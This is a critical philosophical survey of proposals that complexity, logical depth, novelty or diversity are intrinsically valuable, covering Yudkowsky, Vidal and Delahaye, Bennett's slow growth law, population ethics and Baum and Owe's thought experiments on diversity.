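Simple goals can also have complicated results. One commenter pointed out that organisms behave roughly as if they were trying to have as many offspring as possible, and the result is the biosphere. Others replied that this isn't complexity in Kolmogorov's sense. If a goal and the set of possible outcomes both have short descriptions, then "the outcome that best meets this goal" is a short description of that outcome. This is right if a single outcome is best, but finding it could take longer than the universe has existed. The two sides meant different things by complexity, and a defender of rainforests probably cares more about the kind the first commenter had in mind.

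### Boredom as one value among many

At seventeen, Yudkowsky believed that new ideas were the basic good. He later gave novelty a smaller but still prominent place. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would most damage the future.

Yudkowsky thought that novelty matters at the levels between basic routines and surface details. People don't want to get bored with breathing, or with changing their minds when the evidence changes. He pictured a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it sees its own code and discovers that it has been running the same few routines over and over. Playing one level of a video game forever is repetitive, even if the shade of the pixels changes each time. To a first approximation, he wrote, something is novel if it contains "a learnable element not yet covered by previous insights".

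That is very close to Schmidhuber's definition of the interesting, and Yudkowsky published it nine months before he stood up at the Summit. So he agreed that people value learnable novelty for its own sake, but he objected to making it the only goal and to measuring it in bits saved by compression.

Yudkowsky also denied that every intelligent being would get bored. A machine built to make paperclips would look for better methods as long as searching was worthwhile, then use the best one forever. On this view, boredom evolved because it made animals explore, and people now want novelty even when exploring gains them nothing. A critic on LessWrong replied that any efficient agent shows something like boredom while much of its world is still unexplored. Yudkowsky could accept this, because boredom that ends when the search does would not prevent a monotonous future.

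The economist Robin Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boredom or just his own. He said plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and when they want a new car, they want it for the status. Another reader contrasted people who can enjoy Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the latest Final Fantasy, and asked whether it was fair for the second group to use so much more energy on their fun. If people differ this much, requiring every life to contain a steady supply of new insights would make some people worse off.

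Eleven days later, in "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky described what happens if one value is missing. Leaving out novelty leads to a future of endless replays. A mind that cares about discoveries but not about experience goes on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Schmidhuber's reward does not reflect this second loss, since it counts saved bits whether or not anybody feels anything. He regarded consciousness as a by-product of an agent's compressing data about itself, so he might deny that this case is possible. One reader of the post commented that a universe divided among rival paperclip makers might be quite interesting, but that he still saw no reason to want it.

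### Proposals to value complexity directly

Some people on LessWrong returned to the older idea that complexity is valuable in itself. One commenter thought it "pretty clear" that society's goals should include the complexity of the universe, the environment and minds, as an objective value that might even be sufficient by itself. The replies were sceptical. One said that complexity which doesn't hit some target is just randomness. Another predicted that pursuing any formal definition of complexity would end with a universe covered in noise or fractals. He suggested that people love complexity only because they want many different things, and that the desire for it would disappear if all of those wants were satisfied. A third commenter asked the advocates to answer this directly, and got a reply that discussed living things and entropy but didn't define complexity.

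The prediction about fractals is too sweeping, because it depends on the measure. Logical depth excludes both noise and any fractal that a computer can draw quickly, but nobody in the exchange proposed it.

In 2012 a user called Dmytry made a more careful case in *complexity based moral values*. He suggested that people already use a rough sense of complexity when they make moral judgements. Happiness that comes through intricate experiences and an intricate brain seems worth having, while happiness from a wire, a resistor and a battery seems revolting, and he thought its simplicity made it so. He also noted that many people rank animals by the complexity of their behaviour when deciding which to eat.

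One critic replied that people want each other to be happy for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple, rather than for just any complex reason. The critic thought it good to enjoy a fine painting, but odd to be overjoyed because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars on the way to work was prime. Dmytry answered that this was a bad example, because the arithmetic is trivial next to what a brain does when it looks at a painting. He thought that enjoying code-breaking was a respectable kind of happiness, even though the material is nonsense. The critic replied that a function picked at random, with as much complexity as human vision, would look like an enormous scrambling rule and nothing like vision. Dmytry said that they must be using different definitions of complexity, and pointed to another post for his.

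Dmytry's battery example can be tested by replacing the battery with a machine of ten thousand parts, all of them needed, that delivers exactly the same jolt to the same place in the brain. If simplicity were the problem, this should be a great improvement, but it is hard to see it as any improvement. Dmytry could say that the complexity has to be in the experience, not the apparatus. That seems more plausible, but then his claim is about rich experience, and someone who values friendship and understanding for their own sake would also reject the wire, whether a battery or the machine powered it.

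Another reader compared complexity in morality to consistency in belief. True beliefs are always consistent, but making beliefs consistent doesn't guarantee that they are true, since someone may change a true belief to fit a false one. Similarly, good lives may turn out to be complex, but making them more complex may not always make them better. Dmytry liked the comparison but pointed out that mathematicians get a great deal out of consistency alone. He also said that he was describing how people judge, not proposing a goal for a machine.

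Dmytry thought his idea could solve Yudkowsky's 2007 puzzle about whether it is worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. If the harms are simply added up, the specks are worse once there are enough of them. Dmytry proposed measuring the complexity of the whole situation instead. A trillion nearly identical specks take hardly longer to describe than one, so they might never add up to something as complex as a long torture. But greater complexity makes the torture worse in this example and happiness better in the example of the wire, so Dmytry needs another criterion to distinguish good experiences from bad ones.

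## Logical depth as a measure of value, 2014–2026

Dmytry's critics kept asking which kind of complexity he meant. In 2018 Vidal, a philosopher in Brussels, and Delahaye, a computer scientist in Lille, proposed an ethics based on the intrinsic value of organized complexity, for any being that can value things, including machines and extraterrestrials. They gave complexity an exact measure, logical depth, which is the running time of the shortest program that produces a thing, and cited a 2014 talk on ethics by Bennett. On their view, a thing is worth more if it would be harder to rebuild.

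### Energy, information and history

Vidal and Delahaye first considered measuring complexity by energy. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson had defined a system's complexity as the rate at which energy flows through it, divided by its mass. His measure applies to stars, plants and cities, and by it people are far more complex than the Sun, which gives off only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. But no energy flows through a painting, so a painting would have no complexity and no value. Patterns in the Game of Life grow more complex even though energy plays no role in the game. And since the 1960s the number of computations a machine can do with a given amount of energy has doubled about every eighteen months, so energy is a poor guide to computation. The measure also overstates the complexity of household appliances. A half-kilogram hair dryer that draws 1,500 watts would be about two hundred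 times as complex as a human brain.

Counting the solar energy that went into making a thing, as some ecologists do, works no better. An aluminium ingot takes a great deal of energy to produce but is still a plain block of metal. Kolmogorov complexity fails because random strings score highest.

Depth appeals to Vidal and Delahaye because it favours simple explanations and also counts every step of work that a thing's simplest explanation requires. They were somewhat tentative in an earlier draft, where they called depth "certainly a first approximation" of what they were looking for.

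Szabo had objected to the second idea in the 1990s. He granted that deep things are often valuable, because parts that took a long time to evolve or design tend to be reusable. But he argued that depth measures cost, and that calling something valuable because it was expensive is a mistake like Marx's labour theory of value. Replacing the last California condor would cost far more than replacing the billionth cow, but the cow is more useful to someone who wants a meal or a jacket.

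Vidal and Delahaye could answer that meals and jackets have instrumental value, while their theory is about intrinsic value. Even so, people don't usually value a thing just because it would be hard to rebuild. A feud between two villages may have taken two centuries to develop, and nobody could recreate it if it ended, but that is no reason to keep it going.

### The slow growth law

Bennett points out that the second law of thermodynamics would allow a bottle of sterile broth to turn into bacteria, because the change releases free energy. In practice, this never happens unless somebody adds a bacterium. He attributes this to what he calls the slow growth law, which prevents complexity from increasing quickly but allows it to increase slowly, as it did when life began.

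The law is a theorem for logical depth. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* states that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

To prove this, suppose that $x$ is shallow, meaning that some program $p$ outputs it quickly and cannot be shortened by much. Suppose also that a short, fast program $q$ turns $x$ into $y$. Running $p$ and then $q$ outputs $y$ and takes little longer than running $p$ alone. The combined program cannot be shortened by much either, because a much shorter version of it would give a much shorter version of $p$. So $y$ also has a quick and plausible origin, which makes it shallow.

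Vidal and Delahaye think that, before anyone did an experiment, this law could have refuted spontaneous generation, the old belief that living things arise from broth or mud within days. This claim is too strong because the law limits steps of computation, not days, so one would also need to know how many steps chemistry can take in a day. In a litre of water, molecules collide very roughly $10^{38}$ times a second. Pasteur's experiments with sealed and swan-necked flasks were still necessary.

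The law matters for ethics because it limits how quickly depth can grow but not how quickly it can be destroyed. A library that took centuries to write can burn in an afternoon, and no equally quick process will bring the books back unless copies survive. This is a good reason to be careful with anything valuable and deep. But the village feud may be deep too, so the law can't explain why a library is worth saving.

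### Three imperatives

The theory's three imperatives are to preserve organized complexity, to augment it, and to recursively promote whatever preserves or augments it. Vidal and Delahaye use "recursively" to mean that people should also support the things that support complexity, and the things that support those. A composer who writes a new piece adds to the world's complexity directly. Recording the piece makes it less likely to disappear, founding a music library protects the recording, and helping a government raise taxes for libraries protects the library. A library's alarm system may be quite simple, but it has value because it protects the collection.

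This third imperative is a rule about instrumental value, and any theory of the good could include a similar one. A hedonist would also fund whatever protects happiness, and whatever protects those safeguards. Only the first two imperatives depend on the claim that complexity is good in itself.

Their arguments for preservation also rest partly on usefulness. Stretches of DNA with no present function may acquire one in later generations, and non-Euclidean geometry had little practical use until Einstein needed it for general relativity. They also accept that preserving a thing's function is sometimes enough. They point out that nobody misses vacuum-tube computers, because modern ones can perform the same operations. That is sensible, but it suggests that people valued the old machines for what they did. If depth itself were valuable, losing the last vacuum-tube computer would be a loss even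 if modern computers outperformed it.

The first two imperatives can conflict, as they do for the librarian with full shelves. Suppose a city could demolish its medieval quarter to build a research campus that would, within a century, produce far more organized complexity than the demolition destroyed. Vidal and Delahaye say that preserving may sometimes matter less than augmenting or promoting, but they give no rule for deciding when.

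### Five ways to add up depth

People who agreed on the depth of each thing would still have to decide what to maximize. Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components, which could be people, countries or galaxies, and list five possible goals. The last is called Nashian, after the mathematician John Nash.

Suppose one library holds two identical books of depth 100, and another holds two different books of depths 100 and 60. Suppose also that the depths of unrelated books add up.

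| Rule | What to maximize | Identical books (100 and 100) | Different books (100 and 60) | Better library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Depth of the whole collection | 100 | 160 | Different books |
| Additive | Sum of the depths | 200 | 160 | Identical books |
| Egalitarian | Smallest depth | 100 | 60 | Identical books |
| Elitist | Largest depth | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| Product (Nashian) | Product of the depths | 10,000 | 6,000 | Identical books |

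Most readers would choose the library with two different books, and only the global rule ranks it higher. That ranking depends on adding the books' depths, which makes sense if one computer works out the books one after the other. Two computers working side by side would finish when the slower one did, so the second library would have a depth of about 100 and the global rule would give a tie.

The other rules have odder results. If the components are celestial bodies, the egalitarian rule makes it everyone's first duty to improve the asteroid with the least depth. Under the product rule, a single blank notebook, with a depth of zero, would make a whole library worthless. The additive rule is supposed to spread complexity evenly, but a sum doesn't depend on how it is spread. A book of depth 200 and a blank notebook score the same as two books of depth 100.

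Vidal and Delahaye don't choose among the five rules. They say that each has arguments in its favour, and that a utilitarian also has to decide whether to maximize total happiness, average happiness or the happiness of the worst off. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the problem is peculiar to their theory, but they rely on different rules in different places. They use the global rule when they say that destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last, or that members of an endangered species deserve special care. The additive rule would count each copy in full. They need something closer to the egalitarian rule when they defend equal rights. Until they settle on one rule, the theory can support opposite decisions about the same two libraries.

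### Finding out how deep a thing is

No program can calculate the depth of every string. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, but each shorter program found for a string lowers the estimate and brings it closer to the true value. An estimate of depth can rise or fall as new programs are found. Someone who knew nothing about pi would take its first million binary digits for noise and call them shallow. After finding a short but slow program for them, she would call them deep. If she then found a fast program that was only slightly longer, she would have to lower her estimate.

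Something like this did happen with pi. For $n$ digits, a simple series takes roughly $n^2$ steps, while the best methods take roughly $n(\log_2 n)^2$. For a million binary digits, that is

$$10^{12} \text{ steps against about } 4 \times 10^8.$$

Just copying the digits takes about a million steps. Vidal and Delahaye define depth as the running time of the single shortest program, and very short programs for pi tend to be slow, so on their definition the digits may have a depth of around $10^{12}$. Bennett's definition also admits programs slightly longer than the shortest one. If it allows up to 10,000 extra bits, the fast program qualifies and the depth drops by a factor of about 2,500, which makes the digits only a few hundred times as deep as a string of zeros.

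Vidal and Delahaye also give the prime numbers as an example of a deep string. But the ancient method of crossing out multiples finds every prime below a million with fewer than three million crossings-out, so that string is very shallow. They seem to recognize this later in the paper, where they say that people were right to publish large tables of primes in the nineteenth century, and that it now makes more sense to delete them because a computer can quickly produce the numbers again.

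They don't consider uncomputability a serious obstacle, because researchers already use approximations of Kolmogorov complexity for practical tasks such as filtering spam. One could also define depth for more limited computers. Doty and Moser did this in two ways in *Feasible Depth* (2007), and proved that random and trivial sequences are still shallow and that a slow growth law still holds. Their results are about infinite sequences, so they can't be used to calculate the depth of a painting. Nobody can measure happiness exactly either, but people can usually tell when they are in pain, and they have no similar way to check an estimate of depth.

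Another difficulty is deciding where an object's history begins. Vidal and Delahaye ask whether a person's history starts at her birth, her parents' birth, the origin of life or the origin of the universe. They leave this open and note that people who measure the solar energy in things face the same question. If the history starts with life on Earth, and the number of steps is roughly proportional to time, then everything a woman has learned and experienced in thirty years adds less than one part in a hundred million to her depth, so she is hardly deeper than a newborn or a mouse. If it starts at birth, a newborn has almost no depth.

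Including a thing's makers in its history has another strange result. In *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, the physician Ken Solis (2022) points out that a microprocessor would be deeper than the people who designed it, since its history contains theirs and a little more.

### Deep and worthless

A long computation can be pointless. Someone could start with a row of a million cells, all white except one, and repeatedly apply a simple rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours'. With a suitable rule, the rows soon look random. Running it for a billion steps and saving only the last row takes $10^{15}$ updates, or about twelve days on a computer that does a billion a second. Nobody would learn anything from that row or enjoy looking at it, yet if there is no shortcut to computing it, it is about two and a half million times as deep as a million digits of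 pi.

On the theory, leaving the computer on for another twelve days would make the world better still. Replying that the electricity should go to something deeper and more interesting doesn't help if the power would otherwise go to waste, and "more interesting" brings in a standard other than depth. Vidal and Delahaye face a similar problem with science. They say that the most important theories are those that required the most effort, then add that they mean "a well-formed and well-informed effort". This excludes attempts to square the circle, which can be extremely long, but depth counts steps regardless of how well informed the person taking them is.

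Vidal and Delahaye come closest to the problem when they praise Bitcoin. Its record of transactions, the blockchain, grows by one block about every ten minutes. To add a block, computers guess numbers, combine each guess with the block's contents, and put the result through a scrambling function until the output starts with a long run of zeros. By 2018 the run had to be more than seventy binary digits long, which took over $10^{21}$ guesses on average. Such a block is strong evidence that someone did that work, just as seventy heads in a row would be strong evidence of a great many coin tosses. Vidal and Delahaye are therefore probably right that the blockchain is deep. They note that its depth makes it almost impossible to forge, and offer it as a concrete example of the link between depth and intrinsic value.

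The example seems to show the opposite. Depth matters to Bitcoin's users because it makes cheating expensive, so its value to them is instrumental. The computer scientist Hector Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, objected that mining increases the depth of the world "without any evident benefit" while using up natural resources. Mining does have a benefit, since it secures the currency, but his objection holds for any part of the work that security doesn't need. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced mining with a different way of securing its record and cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent. If depth were intrinsically valuable, there would have been something to regret in this besides the miners' loss of income, but hardly anyone could say what it was.

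Some art has the reverse problem, because it is valuable without seeming deep. A white canvas, for example, takes very little computation to produce. Vidal and Delahaye suggest that the depth of minimalist art may lie in the new relations it creates between the work and the world. Perhaps, but a canvas painted white by a decorator also has countless relations to the world. Someone has to decide which relations count, a difficulty Nozick also had with the music and the gramophone record.

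### Two equally deep minds

Two minds could have the same memories and talents and equally long histories, yet one could be in constant agony and the other content. If the whole difference between them comes down to one setting, a short, fast program could turn an exact description of either mind into a description of the other. By the slow growth law, neither can then be much deeper than the other, so if depth measures value, they must be almost equally good.

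This case is worse for the theory than that of the two diseases, where a defender could grant the elaborate disease a little extra value and still condemn the suffering. Here, the theory gives no grounds for condemning the suffering unless it reduces depth somewhere. Goertzel counted joy as a separate value, so he could say that the contented mind is better off. Vidal and Delahaye can't say this because they want a single concept as their foundation.

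They do try to explain why pain is bad. They say that hurting a person damages her structure or makes her less effective, and that pleasure and pain evolved because they help animals survive. They add that stress makes reproduction less likely, and that happy people build up their abilities and relationships. All of this may be true of most people most of the time, but it makes agony bad only because of its effects, and we can change the example to remove those effects. Suppose the mind in agony works as well as the other, or its agony leads it to write slightly deeper music. Under the theory, nobody would then have a reason to turn the dial, and there may even be a reason not to.

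Vidal and Delahaye also suggest, more modestly, that depth describes what people do value rather than what they ought to value. The example of the two minds counts against this too, since almost everyone would rather be the contented one.

### The murderer, the dictatorship and the genius

Vidal and Delahaye anticipate several objections, including that their theory would require people to respect a murderer because he is biologically complex. They answer "Of course not", because he has destroyed organized complexity and may destroy more. But they also reject execution, since it would destroy his complexity, and conclude that society has to protect both itself and him.

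This conclusion is roughly the same as that of many legal systems, though "of course not" is misleading, because the murderer evidently keeps a good deal of value. The reasons for it are also strange. The painter Caravaggio killed a man in Rome in 1606, fled, and painted some of his greatest pictures in the four years before he died. If killing is wrong because it reduces the world's organized complexity, those paintings could in principle make up for it. Most people admire the paintings but don't think they make up for the killing, even in part.

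To choose between a democracy and a dictatorship of about equal complexity, Vidal and Delahaye would compare how much complexity each is likely to produce. They admit that if totalitarian societies turned out to be better at preserving and creating it, "then they should be preferred", but they believe that democracies do more for diversity, art and science. They may be right, but the Soviet Union is an awkward example because it had superb mathematicians, including Kolmogorov, and great composers. If it had produced more deep work than its democratic rivals, then by their standard its labour camps would have counted against it only insofar as they prevented such work.

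Their answer about the genius is the weakest. They concede that a strict application of the theory would "at first sight" give a genius more value than an average person. They reply that people generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that denying this would cause serious social and political difficulties. They add that equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and therefore with "global social efficiency".

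That is a reason to treat people as equals even if they are not. It also applies only where unequal treatment would have social effects. Suppose a firefighter can save one of two strangers, a brilliant physicist or a man who has never read a book, and nobody will know that she had a choice. There are no political difficulties to avoid, so the theory favours the physicist. Danaher raised the same problem for Nozick and admitted that he had no solution.

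### From depth to systems, functions and minds

Other writers have kept the link between complexity and value while changing what the complexity has to be, or what has to have it.

The philosopher Eric Steinhart stays close to the idea of slow growth but extends it to religion. Richard Dawkins had argued that a God able to design the world would have to be complex, and that complex things arise only after a long evolution. In *Gods Evolve*, Steinhart accepts that principle and concludes that there are many natural gods, each the product of a long line of simpler ones. He thinks later gods are more perfect as well as more complex. His book *Believing in Dawkins* contains what he calls a "complexity liturgy", with spiritual lessons. But gradual accumulation explains only how complex things arise. The malaria parasite also has a long line of simpler ancestors, and nobody calls it more perfect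 than they were, so Steinhart needs a separate reason to think that perfection increases with complexity.

Zenil, who had worked with Delahaye on estimating the depth of images, thought that maximizing depth gives too little guidance. It clearly favours funding science and building museums, but he couldn't use it to decide whether to have children, torture an animal or kill a neighbour. He exaggerates about the neighbour, since killing certainly destroys something deep and any gain in depth from it is usually guesswork. He is closer to the truth about the animal, because torture that leaves no lasting damage may hardly reduce depth. He also complained that a defender can meet almost any counterexample by saying that nobody can foresee how depth will grow, much as believers appeal to God's hidden plan. And he noticed that if something else could increase depth more efficiently than people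 do, people might become irrelevant.

Zenil proposed a hybrid instead. For everyday choices he preferred rules that a person or a machine can follow and simulate step by step, and he left less computable principles for the long run. He rated this hybrid strong at both explaining what people do and guiding them, and rated maximizing depth "medium" at the first and "weak" at the second. But being easy to compute doesn't make a rule good. Anyone can follow the rule "Torture every third visitor", and any computer can simulate it. To reject it, Zenil has to borrow from another theory, such as one that opposes unnecessary pain. His hybrid allows this, but the values would then come from that other theory.

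Solis gave up measuring complexity because every measure he knew of seemed flawed. He instead identified complex systems by traits that most complexity scientists accept. Such a system has many interacting parts without central control, needs a flow of energy, organizes itself and behaves in ways that nobody could predict from its parts. Many scientists also require it to adapt. These criteria exclude the pointless string, which just sits on a disk, as well as novels and symphonies, which Solis thinks have only instrumental value. He says that an alien who knew nothing of human culture would see a Raphael as a canvas with pigment on it.

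A serious drawback of Solis's view is that it gives intrinsic value to the London Stock Exchange but not to Beethoven's Ninth, because he thinks complex systems have intrinsic value and counts stock markets among them. He allows that an improvising jazz band may qualify, though a recording of the same performance presumably wouldn't.

Solis argues that complex systems have intrinsic value because without them there would be no moral agents and therefore no ethics. But this shows only that they are necessary for value, as oxygen is, not that they are valuable for their own sake. He excludes atoms and the Sun, which are also necessary, because people can't significantly affect them. That explains why nobody has duties towards the Sun, but not why it would lack value.

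Solis addresses complex evils, which Vidal and Delahaye can address only by counting effects on depth. He holds that people should perpetuate only complexity that is "net positive". A system fails this test if it harms others intentionally or needlessly, or if it seriously harms more complex systems. Smallpox and the plague bacterium fail because of "the misery that they impose on higher organisms". Few people would disagree, but misery isn't a lack of complexity. The test gives the right answer because it includes welfare, and once welfare is included, it is hard to see what complexity adds.

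In *Life's Complex Specified Information Is a Kind of Value*, Keas and Gould (2026) try to introduce a standard without appealing to welfare by requiring that a complex thing have a function. By complex specified information they mean an arrangement that is very unlikely to arise by chance, meets requirements fixed independently of it, and therefore does something. A gene that codes for a working protein, an aeroplane and a paragraph of clear prose all have it, but noise and the last row of the pointless computation don't. They adapted the concept from William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, though they say they make no claims about how life originated.

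Keas and Gould argue that this information is a fourth kind of value, alongside truth, moral goodness and beauty, because it shares three features with them. It has standards of correctness, as when a diseased heart fails to pump as it should. It is rare among the possible arrangements of the same parts, and it comes in degrees. But one of their own illustrations, a royal flush in poker, shows why these features aren't enough. The rules of the game determine what counts as a royal flush, only one five-card hand in 649,740 is one, and poker hands rank from worst to best. Yet nobody thinks that poker hands are a further kind of intrinsic value.

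Cruel things can also function perfectly. Very few arrangements of metal make a working thumbscrew, and a good one does exactly what its maker intended. Pain has a function too. A child's nerves are working as they should when she burns her hand and feels pain, and the rare people who can't feel pain have a disorder that often leads to injury. An anaesthetist who numbs the hand interferes with a properly functioning system. Keas and Gould could reply that she does it to help the child, and that moral value outweighs functional value. That is surely right, but it means we can't use proper function to determine which of the two equally deep minds is better off.

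The philosopher Kelly Smith (2014), in *Manifest Complexity*, had already tied intrinsic value to minds rather than to complexity in general. He wanted an ethics for encounters with life beyond Earth, and began with the traditional view that reason gives a being intrinsic value. He concluded that reason, flexible social behaviour and culture evolve together, and that beings with all three have full intrinsic value. In his view, animals such as dogs, which can take part in such a society without understanding its ethics, have some intrinsic value. Microbes, plants and lifeless things have none, so people need not give up a colony on Mars for the sake of Martian bacteria.

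Smith also offers complexity as a foundation for his theory, though he calls this "highly speculative". Aristotle thought that all human action aims at happiness, and Smith suggests that perhaps all life aims at greater complexity, with scientific societies as the best means to it. But Gould's drunkard reaches the gutter without aiming at it, so a trend towards complexity isn't evidence of a goal. The suggestion would also undermine the rest of Smith's theory. If complexity were the goal of life, people would matter as a means to it, and anything better at producing it would matter more.

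Smith's other argument doesn't depend on complexity. He thinks any creature capable of ethics will agree that creatures like itself come first, and that such universal agreement is the closest ethics can get to objective truth. The agreement is weak evidence, because a parliament made up of landowners would also agree that landowners come first. But Smith handles the genius better than Vidal and Delahaye do. He gives intrinsic value to a species first and then to every member, including a castaway who will never see anyone again and a person with limited powers of reasoning. Since he also thinks nobody may use such a being in ways that don't serve its own ends, he can explain why, however deep the suffering mind's music is, it is wrong to leave that mind as it is.

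## Copies and diversity: whether a second identical thing adds value

Smith gives the same intrinsic value to every member of a rational species, so a second person adds as much as the first. In the 1250s, by contrast, Thomas Aquinas wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone (quoted in First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference*). He thought "two natures are better than one only", because the perfection of the universe depends on how many kinds of thing it contains, not on how many individuals there are of one kind.

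Preferring an angel and a stone to two angels conflicts with simple addition. If an angel is worth $a$ and a stone is worth a smaller amount $s$, then two angels are worth $2a$, which is more than $a + s$. To justify the preference, one must hold either that the second angel adds less value than a stone does, or that variety has value of its own. Aquinas's reason was that a universe with many grades of being resembles God more closely. People who don't think the universe exists to resemble God need a different reason for the preference.

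### Diminishing value

Hurka (1983) similarly argued in *Value and population size* that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from its effects on those who already exist. According to Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, Hurka noted that people work hard to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because so few are left, and he thought the same might apply to human beings.

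James, in *Rarity and Endangerment*, offers another explanation for the care people take of rare animals. The last breeding pair of a parrot species is valuable as a means of keeping the species going, and this instrumental value rises steeply as numbers fall. The very last parrot can't breed, so it has little of this value beyond postponing the extinction while it lives. If James is right, people's care for rare animals is poor evidence that common ones are worth less for their own sake.

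Hurka's theory was meant to improve on two simpler ones. Adding up welfare implies that some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a billion people with wonderful lives, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Averaging welfare implies that it is wrong to create very happy people who are slightly less happy than everyone else. Hurka's theory behaves like adding for small populations and like averaging for large ones.

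Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, replied that Hurka's compromise has nearly all the faults of averaging. Suppose someone could create a happy hermit who would never meet anybody. On Hurka's theory, whether this makes the world better can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their welfare affects the average. Hudson preferred to add up welfare and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Stefánsson and a co-author (2021) later calculated that theories like Hurka's have consequences that should also seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion.

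Sider found a formula that avoids Hudson's objection. It ranks the happy lives from best to worst and gives each a little less weight than the one before:

$$u_1 + \frac{u_2}{r} + \frac{u_3}{r^2} + \cdots$$

Here $u_1$ is the welfare of the happiest person and $r$ is slightly more than one. Adding a happy person now always improves the world, however well people lived in ancient Egypt. If $r$ is 1.01, any number of lives worth one unit each add up to less than 101 units, so a huge population of drab lives can't outweigh a billion wonderful ones.

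The formula adds up miserable lives separately but in the same way. If a tyrant tortures people equally badly, all the victims after the first thousand, however many there are, together add less than 0.01% to the total harm. Sider didn't endorse the formula, and said it also has extreme results for distributive justice. Parfit thought that one more life of unbearable suffering should never count for less because there have already been others, and this is hard to dispute.

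The difference between these theories and plain addition may also matter less than it seems. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many theories that don't simply add up value agree with some theory that does when a choice leaves a large enough background population unaffected.

### How to measure diversity

Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher who founded the deep ecology movement, and George Sessions wrote in the movement's 1984 platform that the richness and diversity of life forms are "values in themselves". They added that people may reduce this richness and diversity only to satisfy vital needs, which presumably include eradicating diseases such as smallpox.

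Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, doubt that arguments like Naess's show much about diversity in general. Naess valued the diversity of life as part of a larger good, the fulfilment of nature's potential. A formal dining room also needs several kinds of cutlery, but that doesn't make a diversity of cutlery good in itself.

Anyone who values diversity in general needs a way to measure how much of it a collection has. Baum and Owe start from a definition by Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy. By his definition, diversity increases with the number of types, how evenly individuals are spread among them, and how different the types are from each other.

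Ecologists often combine the number of types and their evenness in the Shannon index. This is Shannon's entropy with natural logarithms, using each type's share of the individuals in place of a symbol's probability. With two equally common types, the index is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

| 100 individuals | Shannon index |
|---|---|
| All of one type | 0 |
| 50 of each of two types | 0.69 |
| 25 of each of four types | 1.39 |
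| 97 of one type and 1 of each of three others | 0.17 |

The collection in the bottom row has four types but scores much lower than one with two equally common types. Suppose it consists of 97 rabbits, a goat, a pig and a tortoise on an island. Shooting 96 of the rabbits would raise the index from 0.17 to 1.39. By this measure an extra rabbit makes the island less diverse, so someone who cared only about the index would favor shooting them.

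The index also ignores how different the types are. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, points out that such measures count two species of ant as being as diverse as an ant and a primate. He prefers the economist Martin Weitzman's measure, which adds up the distances between the members of a collection. For species, the distance could be the time since their last common ancestor. If two ants diverged 50 million years ago, and ants and monkeys 600 million years ago, the two ants score 50, one ant and a monkey score 600, and all three score 650. The distance between an exact copy and its original is zero, so the copy adds nothing to the score.

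### The capsule, the box and the genie

Baum and Owe, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute think tank, asked whether diversity of every kind is intrinsically valuable. Earlier writers had mostly considered the diversity of species or of human groups. Baum and Owe argue that diversity can have intrinsic value even though it is a relation between things, because it is internal to a group in the same way that height is internal to a person.

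Several philosophers have offered cases in which diversity seems worthless or bad. Patrick Shin thought it absurd to care about the racial diversity of a gang of bank robbers or of their hostages, but Baum and Owe disagree. Mathieu Bouville noted that prisons would become more diverse if they held more women. Baum and Owe take this to show only that other values can outweigh diversity.

Bouville and Sahotra Sarkar also observed that a healthy, wealthy population becomes more diverse if some of its members fall ill or lose their money. Baum and Owe reply that poverty is bad mainly because of what it does to people. If a rich family and a poor family are as happy as two rich families, it is not obvious which pair is better. Baum and Owe add that people who value diversity usually want different types of thing, not different amounts of the same thing. Conservationists want many species, but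 they don't want one forest to have half as many animals as another just for contrast.

Baum and Owe then adapt Moore's isolation test. They imagine that the universe is about to be destroyed and that humanity can save three objects in a capsule nobody will ever open. If the choices were cups, balls and shoes, Baum and Owe would send one of each rather than three cups. They would ordinarily see no value in such trivial variety, and they recognize that they may want it here only because the objects would be the last relics of civilization. So they replace the objects with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", about which nobody knows anything except that they differ. They would still want one of each, even if a random process chose the contents. They conclude with confidence that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases.

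But people can also prefer one of each as a hedge. If nobody knows what a blargh is, three blarghs could all be dreadful, and a mixture reduces that risk. Three pebbles known to be equally worthless would be a better test because their known value leaves no reason to hedge, and it is hard to care whether they are all the same shape.

Baum and Owe find diversity harder to judge when the things that vary are harmful. If the capsule must hold three people in pain so bad that they would be better off dead, Baum and Owe tentatively prefer that all three suffer the same kind of pain, because each new kind may be a further evil. They would still prefer a racially diverse group of bank robbers, provided that the robbers' lives went equally well. So whether diversity is good or bad seems to depend on whether the diverse things are themselves good or bad, and critics of complexity make the same point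 about complexity.

In the second thought experiment, a box maximizes the diversity of whatever someone puts in it, with no side effects. Baum and Owe are somewhat drawn to a moderate amount of diversity, since a painting can be too busy as well as too plain. Katie McShane had similarly imagined a natural world with so many different kinds of thing that it lost all unity. But Baum and Owe lean towards thinking that more diversity is always better, other things being equal. They suspect that the preference for moderation comes from taste, the practical harm that too much variety does to ecosystems, and the limits of human minds.

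Even so, they wouldn't fill the box with a hundred objects that are all of different types. They would prefer 80 to 90 types, so that some types have more members than others and the overall pattern is less uniform. The Shannon index is highest when all hundred objects differ, so it can't be the measure they want. They admit that they haven't derived this range precisely, and they offer no formula for it.

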